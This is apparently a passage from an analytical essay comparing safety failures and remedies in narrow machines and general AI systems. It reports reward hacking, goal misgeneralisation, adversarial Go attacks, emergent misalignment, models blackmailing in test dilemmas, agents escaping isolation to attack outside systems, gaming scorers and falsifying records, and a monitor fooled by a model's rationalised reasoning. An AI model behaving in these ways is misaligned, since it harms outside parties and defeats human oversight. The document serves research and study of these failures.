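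| Open-ended planning | No. It calculates where to aim and does not look for other ways to reach a goal | Plans that include avoiding correction | Very little |

Clearer displays and better training would still help keep operators from over-trusting a superintelligence, but probably less than they would on a warship. A Patriot crew with a working link to another radar could have checked a doubtful label. Someone who asks a superintelligence for an economic policy may have nothing to compare the answer with, and the system might be very good at making a wrong answer sound right.

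A machine's awareness that it is being tested can make ordinary test results worthless. Suppose a machine behaves the same way in tests as in use, and misbehaves in one out of every 100 situations. Its chance of passing 300 independent tests is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so 300 clean tests are good evidence that the true rate is below one in 100. But a machine that can recognise a test, and has a reason to behave well only then, could pass all 300 and misbehave every time afterwards.

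A simple machine can also behave differently during tests if people program it to. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. The cars were not aware of anything, and investigators could look for the deception in the company's software and documents. If a system had worked out for itself when people were testing it, investigators might not find any line of code written to deceive them.

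Open-ended planning also weakens the remedies for other failures. An off switch is a good remedy for a machine that is merely too fast, provided someone notices the problem and can reach the switch. A machine that planned broadly enough might copy itself elsewhere before it was switched off, or persuade the operator that nothing was wrong.

The strongest arguments for and against transfer are compatible, because the first concerns dangers and the second concerns remedies. A Patriot battery can show that a person with a veto may approve a fatal mistake, a danger that gets more serious as machines get faster, but it can't show that the veto would hold against a machine trying to get around it.

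The difference also matters for targeting systems themselves. Once engineers put a general model inside a targeting system, they can no longer assume that the last two answers in the second column are "no". Whether either answer changes to "yes" depends on the model and on what the rest of the system lets it do. The engineers would need to test for both, because they couldn't detect either by checking the aiming arithmetic.

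## Safety experiments on narrow and general systems

Experiments can give some idea of how often the failures seen in narrow machines also appear in general ones, and how often the same remedies work, which can't be established by argument alone. Researchers have been documenting failures in game-playing programs since at least 2016, and more recently in language models.

### A boat and a coin

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn points. People play to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle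 and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

This was a specification failure, and it is easy to fix once someone has seen the boat circling. DeepMind (2020) explained that points awarded on the way to a goal can change which strategy is best unless designers choose them carefully. If the boat gained a point for every metre it moved towards the finish and lost a point for every metre it moved away, a full circle would earn nothing.

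Clark and Amodei also suggested letting people judge the program's behaviour, and thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Companies later used human feedback to train chatbots, so the remedy carried over to general systems, at least for ordinary conversation.

A program can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. The researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. It still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

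During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so nothing in those levels favoured the goal the researchers intended. Langosco and colleagues call the resulting failure "goal misgeneralisation". They think it might be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because the program can use all its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

In another of their games, a program needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening the chests. It trained where keys were scarce. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys were useless, so the program was in effect treating keys as a goal rather than just a means of opening chests.

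Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun failure. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins scattered across only the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. Both fixes require someone to notice first that the coin is always next to the right-hand wall. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a program that also learned to go for the coin, by continuing to learn in the new levels without any information about rewards there.

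### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses each move by exploring possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

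Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could look up how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo did no search. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against premature passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against this defended version, and it exploited a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. The attack also worked on the original KataGo.

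| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical defence. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary is a very weak Go player. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, shows it losing to Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another.

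People can also use the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 games out of 15. Other players have since used the same strategy against several other leading programs.

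### Why a superhuman program loses to a weak one

A Go program's rating reflects its average performance in the games it normally plays. Suppose, as an invented example, that KataGo misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000. The flaw would rarely lose it a game against ordinary opponents, however strong, so training would have done little to correct it. But an opponent that can steer most games into that kind of position will win most games, even if it plays badly otherwise.

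KataGo is easier to steer because it doesn't detect the danger. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it loses, and that estimate often drops only one move before the adversary captures the ring. Its developer has suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on larger groups.

The results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human professional who plays normally, and a novice beats the adversary. Some researchers had expected such loops to become rare among very strong players of games like Go. If they had been right, average strength would have been a good guide to reliability.

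The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program people can beat this way isn't superhuman after all. Whether that is right depends on the measure. KataGo is superhuman against people who play ordinary Go, but it wasn't against people who knew about the rings. The M9 gun director was similarly very good against aircraft that flew steadily, but a pilot who knew how it made its predictions could have turned while the shell was in the air.

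### How the defences fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions containing these rings, and later increased the share. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved program and tested two defences of their own (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the kind KataGo used.

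| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Retrained on the defended program | 4,096 | 65% |
| Further practice, to May 2024 | Retrained on the defended program | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
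| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different neural network | Retrained on the new program | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences made KataGo safe, though they made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker won only 4% of games when the nine-round defender searched 4,096 positions per move, and did not improve with more training. But it had used less than 5% as much computing as the defender, and the last attacker in the series still won 42% of its games against a much deeper search.

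Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, and a novice can learn to defend against them from a short explanation. KataGo had practised on a huge number of examples without learning the general principle. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, which gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as difficult for people to learn.

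Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a known, fixed attack but not against an attacker that keeps adapting. They expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go, where the rules are fixed and an attacker can only place stones or pass. This is reasonable, but Go programs may be unusually fragile because most of them learn only by playing themselves. They meet one style of play, whereas a language model learns from text by millions of people.

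Researchers have since applied the method behind the nine rounds to language models. In *GPT-Red* (2026), one model learns to attack others, for example by prompt injection (inserting instructions that divert a model from its task), while a varied group of defending models learns to resist the attacks and still complete their tasks. The defenders' resistance rose fairly steadily on tests kept out of the training, so the method seems to work for language models at least in part. But KataGo also resisted the attacks it had trained against, and new attackers still beat it. Researchers have to keep training new attackers against the finished defenders to find out whether the language models resist new attacks better than KataGo did.

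### Insecure code

The boat, the CoinRun character and KataGo could each fail only inside a game. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that spread much further. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which means they trained the finished model a little more on a small set of examples. In the examples, an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them.

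According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it was trained to do. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. The fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humanity, and sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

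Betley and colleagues first described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The effect did not appear when the training examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security, so bad code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant quietly harming the person it was supposed to help. This explanation fits the results of a replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which found the largest increase in the misalignment rate, 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception.

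The mechanism is similar to CoinRun's. The examples fitted both "write insecure code" and something like "harm the user", and training pushed the model towards the broader rule. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn the narrow rule, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. It also reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the broad misalignment. Nobody could have predicted it from a narrow machine such as a CoinRun program, which has no unrelated abilities for the bad training to affect.

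The effect is common but not universal. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. The paper itself found that models that started out better aligned tended to worsen more, though it notes that they may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

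A few randomly placed coins had nearly fixed the CoinRun program. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested whether mixing good examples in with the insecure code would similarly fix GPT-4o and two other language models. The models trained on the mixture looked aligned on the standard questions. But when the researchers added an instruction that made the conversation look like a coding task, the models gave misaligned answers, and did so more often when the mixture had contained more insecure code.

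The remedy had taught the models to behave well only in some contexts, and they would have passed a standard test. The same could happen in CoinRun if, for instance, the coin moved only in levels with a blue background. But CoinRun levels vary in a limited number of ways, and a researcher can randomise most of them, whereas nobody can list all the contexts in which people use a language model.

### Near-copies of the test and ethical advice

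In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tested models from several companies on fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as a company's agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to expose him. In other dilemmas, the model has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training used ordinary chat and human feedback. This was enough while people mostly chatted with the model, but not once it acted on its own with tools such as email.

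Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas they had generated to be very similar to those in the test, together with responses in which the model behaved well. They also tried training it on quite different material, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

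| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, larger set | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on advice achieved the same result as training on near-copies with about one twenty-eighth of the text, although the model itself never faced a dilemma in the advice text. More importantly, the model trained on advice did best of those compared on a separate set of automated audits covering many other kinds of misbehaviour, which training on near-copies did not reduce.

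Training on near-copies therefore made the test less useful without making the model much safer in general. Anthropic had used such training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Training on advice wasn't enough by itself. Claude had rewritten each answer in the training set to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. They think explaining why one action is better than another works better than just showing the right action. They say they don't fully understand why their methods work, tested mainly small and medium-sized models, and can't rule out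 dangerous behaviour in situations they didn't test.

Training on near-copies failed in much the same way as KataGo's practice on rings. In both cases, the system improved on cases that resembled the examples but kept much of the underlying weakness. Because a language model understands language, its makers can also correct it by explaining the reasons. KataGo can't use an explanation of why a ring of stones isn't safe, though Pelrine could give one to a beginner in a few sentences. Some remedies for general systems may therefore have no precedent in narrow ones.

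By May 2026 Anthropic had used methods like these on every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues report that the models improved. They add that aligning a superintelligence is still unsolved, and that it is not yet known whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. Two models newer than Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, seriously misbehaved, which suggests that the improvement has limits.

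### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, AI companies discovered that some of their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. These incidents are better evidence about general systems than fictional dilemmas are, because the targets were real.

The largest case involved OpenAI's agents, copies of language models that each work on a task for hours using software tools. OpenAI had given each agent a security exercise and meant to keep the agents apart. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR judged that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked,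 more than to steal answers.

Many of these agents were working on an exercise that its designers had accidentally made impossible. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

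METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though METR says such agents are often unreliable. A small part of the investigated agents' communication was also missing from the data. The broad outline is probably accurate because it is based on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, but the more detailed figures are estimates.

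Anthropic published its own assessment in September 2026, covering four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, covered the three incidents known by then. At the time, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated.

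By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, both for recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish the task, and for biased reasoning, since they explained away good evidence that they were on the real internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

To check whether Mythos 5 had made a sincere mistake, Anthropic re-ran it from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. If a sincere mistake had caused the attack, stronger signs that the systems were real should have stopped it. Stronger signs made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the task were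 much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, though in most re-runs it carried on.

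### Chasing a score and reasoning about the setting

OpenAI's agents, like the boat in the lagoon, pursued a passing score when they could not do the task it was supposed to measure. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. Like Wiener's bottle factory, these systems did damage without needing goals of their own.

The boat's remedy also applies here to some extent. If the designers had removed the impossible exercises, most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat would have had less reason to. But the designers did not know those exercises were impossible. It can be hard to tell whether a particular software flaw can be exploited, whereas Clark and Amodei could see what was wrong with the boat by watching it for a minute.

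Unlike the boat, which could only exploit the points as they were, the agents also worked out what a scorer might check and planned around a check that did not exist. Some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. Some looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. Anthropic found no concealment or cooperation between models in its incidents, so these behaviours don't always accompany score-chasing.

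None of the systems in the narrow experiments reasoned about whether its setting was real. The CoinRun program also went wrong when its surroundings changed, but it had no concept of a test. Mythos 5 produced an argument that its actions were harmless and kept to it when the evidence pointed the other way. In a person this would be called rationalising, though the word may not fit a language model. Better training on the hacking task itself would not obviously correct this behaviour, but Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

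This kind of reasoning also makes experiments harder to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. However, the newer models took such actions only after stating, this time correctly, that the setting was simulated. The 30% figure might therefore overstate how often they would do so on the real internet, though they might make the same claim there. KataGo doesn't create this problem because it plays the same way whether or not the game is an experiment.

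Isolation is the simplest remedy for a narrow machine, and Anthropic thinks that cutting its test environments off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented its incidents. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but they found a gap in the isolation. Unlike a gun director, which stays within the limits its engineers set, these agents actively looked for ways around theirs.

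Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. Live monitors that can block a model's actions reliably caught them. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards caught all but the one involving Mythos 5, which they missed because they accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated.

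## Interviews, surveys and official definitions

In 2011, Alexander Kruel began emailing researchers questions about the dangers of advanced AI. They had no capable language models to experiment on, so they had to answer from judgment, and several began by disputing the questions. *XiXiDu’s AI Risk Interview Series*, an archive page that uses Kruel's online pseudonym, dates the interviews to between 2011 and 2013. He posted them on LessWrong, a community blog where many readers already worried about superintelligence.

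### Who answered Kruel

Kruel said he had no well-defined way of choosing people. He wrote to researchers who were famous or often cited, had Wikipedia entries, turned up in his searches for certain terms, or were recommended by readers. About three dozen people appear by name. He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who never replied. Kruel also posted eleven replies without names, mostly from people who declined. One wrote "I am a roboticist and not a futurist", another's employer prohibited such interviews, and a third thought speculating about AI was a waste of time.

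Kruel wanted to raise researchers' awareness of AI risk as well as measure it, and questions written for both purposes can lead people towards an answer. His interviews therefore can't show what share of AI researchers held any view. They are more useful as a record of people's reasons, including their reasons for refusing a question.

In the first version, Kruel asked people for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence". He also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, how quickly a human-level machine might improve itself to massively superhuman ability, and whether any milestone would convince them that human-level AI was within five years.

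### Objections to "human-level"

Patrick Hayes, who had argued in 1995 that the Turing test was harmful, said the question about dates had no answer. Machines were "in some ways superhuman, and have been for many years now", he wrote, and in other ways sub-human or, better, non-human. He thought intelligence was too complicated to measure like sea level. He gave the example of a self-driving car, which he expected to drive far better than any person because its attention wouldn't lapse and it would react faster. His description also fits the M9 gun director.

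Hayes put the chance of extinction from AI at zero and called the idea ludicrous. He imagined a superintelligent machine as an unworldly scholar who answers questions and has no ambitions. That picture doesn't follow from his objection to levels. If machines can surpass people at some tasks and not others, one could surpass them at breaking into computers and still be bad at much else. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 didn't need ambition to do so.

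Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thought the only danger came from "stupid AI that is so bad that it kills us by accident". William Uther, another researcher, believed AI had already killed people, and cited a report about a robotic anti-aircraft cannon that killed nine South African soldiers during a 2007 exercise. South Africa's defence minister later blamed a mechanical failure, so the incident may be a poor example of an AI error. The Patriot missile system's mistakes in 2003 fit Bentley's description better.

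Bentley also thought that truly intelligent computers would be friendly, because people are such effective killers that it would be stupid to oppose them. But a machine that reasoned this way might hide its opposition until people could no longer stop it.

### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford professor and one of the founding researchers in AI, told Kruel that the question needed dividing up because human intelligence has so many components. He thought machines were probably already better than many translators. He said they had also overtaken people at tasks including chess, the quiz show Jeopardy!, some calculus and many kinds of planning and scheduling.

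Nilsson had proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which measures what share of human jobs machines could do. He changed Kruel's question to ask when AI would be able to do about 80% of those jobs at least as well as people. He gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

This is easier to check than "human-level", but the 80% could refer to occupations or to workers. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in ten occupations, where 55 are drivers and each of the other nine occupations has five workers. Machines that can do every job except driving can do 90% of the occupations but the work of only 45% of the workers. If they could instead drive and do five of the other jobs, they could do the work of 80% of the workers but only 60% of the occupations.

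A definition based on a list of jobs also needs to specify which year's jobs it means. Katja Grace, who led an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* in 2014, pointed out that almost everyone used to work in farming. Machines have since replaced most of those workers, so if the list used the jobs of that time, tractors would have reached human level long ago.

The M9 would score close to zero on the employment test because it took over a calculation, not a whole job. But thousands of narrow machines, each built for one job, could pass the test together. Nilsson saw this when he proposed the test in 2005, and he argued that researchers should build general systems that people could teach to do any job, instead of a special-purpose system for each. We would learn a lot about the economy from a pass, but not whether any single machine was general.

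### Breadth, language and a Turing test

Paul Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of Arizona, told Kruel that sixty years of work had shown that "generality is hard, specialization is easy". The earliest expert systems, programs that imitate specialists, already outperformed most people. Cohen thought this was one reason Watson, the IBM program that won at Jeopardy!, was a greater achievement than Deep Blue. He also expected a machine to master a narrow area of science before it had enough common sense to help around the house.

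Cohen added that as long as machines were specialists, people would stay in control and make the ethical decisions. People would have the authority to decide, but they may not have control in practice. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet could have overruled its specialised machine, but trusted the machine's classification of the jet.

Michael Dyer, a computer scientist who worked on language, thought machines could beat people at technical tasks without threatening humans' position. He said that understanding language "makes humans the master of the planet", so the important question was when computers would understand it equally well. Unlike Turing, who used conversation to look for evidence of thinking, Dyer saw language as a source of power. On his view, the M9's inability to converse matters because a machine that can't use language can't dominate people, whether or not we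 call it intelligent.

Watson had not convinced Dyer, who said it could answer a clue about Kitty Hawk by finding that the Wright brothers' names appeared near those words. But it could not read a children's story and explain what the characters wanted. Language models can now do this. Searle would still deny that they understand the story, but Dyer's practical example no longer distinguishes people from machines.

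Language may also matter less to how dangerous a system is than Dyer thought. Like Bengio, a member of Grace's reading group said that systems "quite deficient in some ways" could still be extremely dangerous. A program superb at finding software flaws might do enormous damage even if it couldn't discuss a children's story.

Tim Finin, of the University of Maryland, was one of the few people to give Kruel a milestone. He said he would expect human-level AI within five years of a machine passing "a well constructed, open ended" Turing test. In 2025, researchers reported that machines had passed Turing tests based on five-minute conversations. If Finin counted those, he would expect human-level AI by about 2030. But he had also estimated that it would take a century to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI. Either the 2025 tests were easier than the one he had in mind, or machines learned to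 converse much sooner than he expected.

The computer scientist Peter Gacs told Kruel that people would never have to admit defeat to machines, because they would come to see any task machines took over as unworthy of humans. He expected this pattern, known as the AI effect, to continue even after machines overwhelmingly outperformed people at academic research.

### Naming the abilities

After these objections, Kruel's readers suggested replacing "human-level" with a list of abilities. In a later version he asked about AI "roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming". A reader objected that this still seemed to require a machine to match people at everything on the list, which would be a strange coincidence. A machine that matched people in its weakest subject would probably be far ahead of them in its strongest. Kruel agreed and added "(or better, perhaps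 unevenly)".

The new wording sets a minimum score for each subject but no maximum. Suppose people score 50 in all four subjects. A machine that scores 50, 60, 90 and 400 now counts, although nobody would call it similar to a person. A machine that scores 49, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 does not count because it is one point short in one subject, which shows that a list can also be a poor guide to how powerful a machine is.

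Kruel's list includes neither conversation nor aiming a gun. The M9 doesn't qualify because it could do one mathematical calculation but not mathematics in general. A fluent chatbot doesn't qualify just because it can pass for a person.

Respondents still disagreed about definitions a decade later. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) defined human-level AI as a system that could do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Some of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed called this a dumb definition and offered their own. Ryan Greenblatt thought there was about a 40% chance that the first systems to automate most human labour would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others.

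### The forecasts

Kruel's respondents gave very different dates. The table shows six of them, with Kruel's list of four subjects shortened to "listed abilities".

| Respondent | Forecast for | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | Listed abilities | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| J. Storrs Hall | Listed abilities | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Nils Nilsson | 80% of jobs | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
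| Brandon Rohrer | "Human-level" | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
| Tim Finin | "Human-level" | In 20 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
| Kevin Korb | Listed abilities | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |

Loosemore and Korb answered the same reworded question, but their 50% dates are 180 years apart. The better wording removed one source of confusion without bringing people's expectations much closer together.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. McLean collected some later estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. The forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold gave 2031 and 2032, while a large survey of AI researchers, run by Grace and her colleagues in 2023, gave a median of 2047. The survey results depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when they were asked about every occupation instead,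 the date moved to 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

By late 2026 some people in the industry expected superintelligence much sooner. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had recently warned that it was coming soon. Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

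### Engineers of software that must not fail

In 2013 and 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), interviewed engineers who worked on systems whose failure could be disastrous. He wanted to know whether their methods would still work on much more capable AI.

Emil Vassev had worked with NASA on software for remote space missions. He and his co-authors had written that ordinary development methods can't guarantee reliable software, and that formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification, tend to do better. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014), Muehlhauser told him that AI scientists seemed to have at least two cultures. Some wanted to build a working system first and make it safe near the end, because formal methods could handle only very limited systems. Others thought strong guarantees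 were possible only if engineers designed for safety from the start.

Muehlhauser himself drew a comparison with aircraft autopilot software. In an October 2013 conversation, notes of which were published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he explained that engineers design such software very differently from a program that only has to solve problems efficiently, because they want guarantees about what it will do. He called the analogy imperfect, and expected the easiest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge", or clumsy patchwork. He was right that companies would choose a route without such guarantees, since nobody can prove much about what a large neural network will do.

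One obstacle was the amount of work a proof required. Gerwin Klein, another of Muehlhauser's interviewees, had led the work on seL4, the core of an operating system. By 2009 his team had proved that seL4's 8,700 lines of code met their specification, in a proof of about 200,000 lines. At that ratio, a program of 10 million lines would need a proof of about 230 million lines.

Better tools can reduce the labour, but a proof still needs a specification. Klein's team could define exactly what an operating system should do when a program asks for memory, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "do what people want". A proof would not have saved the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, because the factory did exactly what he specified.

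Adaptation makes the problem harder. MIRI (2014) gave the example of a Mars rover that has to act alone because people on Earth can't steer it directly. Such machines may have to make irreversible decisions in changing surroundings with very few mistakes. MIRI thought safety research on them was improving but still lagged behind what the machines could do.

Formal methods might still help with a superintelligence by making its container more reliable. The software that controls a model's network access is much more like an operating system than the model is, so engineers may be able to prove things about it. That would have been useful in 2026, when OpenAI's agents found a gap in their isolation. But a verified container offers no protection if an operator connects it to the internet by mistake, as happened at Anthropic, or if the system persuades an operator to let it out.

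### The split between research communities

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that people who worked on AI's existing harms and people who worried about its distant future had more in common than their disputes suggested. Research on making systems reliable and understandable could serve both groups, and the rules and institutions that governments set up for present systems would affect how they dealt with later ones.

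Their argument about institutions is probably safer. An agency that has learned to investigate accidents with narrow machines will already have inspectors and legal powers when a more dangerous system arrives. The inspectors and powers would be useful even if none of the technical methods carried over.

McLean's interviews, conducted in 2023 and early 2024, show why many safety researchers came to study existing systems. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a modified language model, while four expected something quite different. Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on language models even if another kind of AI was more likely, because nobody can study a system that has not been invented. Daniel Filan urged caution, recalling that many people had expected general AI to resemble the Go program AlphaGo when it was the exciting breakthrough.

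McLean's sample leaves out an important part of the dispute. Many of those interviewed criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to answer.

Larger studies suggest that the research topics overlap more than the researchers do. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, reviews mostly peer-reviewed research on AI safety and finds a great deal of practical work on present systems, including how to resist attacks and how to understand the way models reach their answers. It argues from this that AI safety need not mean concern about extinction. The review shows that much of the field studies problems that more capable systems might also have, but counting papers can't show whether the solutions will work on those systems.

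In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into AI safety and AI ethics, then counted who worked with whom. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. These figures only roughly measure the gap Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about, since many safety papers concern present systems. But they suggest that a few researchers carry most of the ideas between the fields, so the exchange could shrink quickly if those researchers stopped.

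Many AI experts also don't know the main arguments about superintelligence. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for a 2025 paper and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An engineer who has never heard of the idea could design a good off switch for a narrow machine without asking whether a more capable machine would try to disable it.

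Some people who work on superintelligence don't want to use "safety" for everything. According to notes published by MIRI (2014), Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, told Muehlhauser in January 2014 that he would interest other researchers in AI safety by pointing to the bad results of poorly engineered systems and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar essay, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that the approach did not excite some people.

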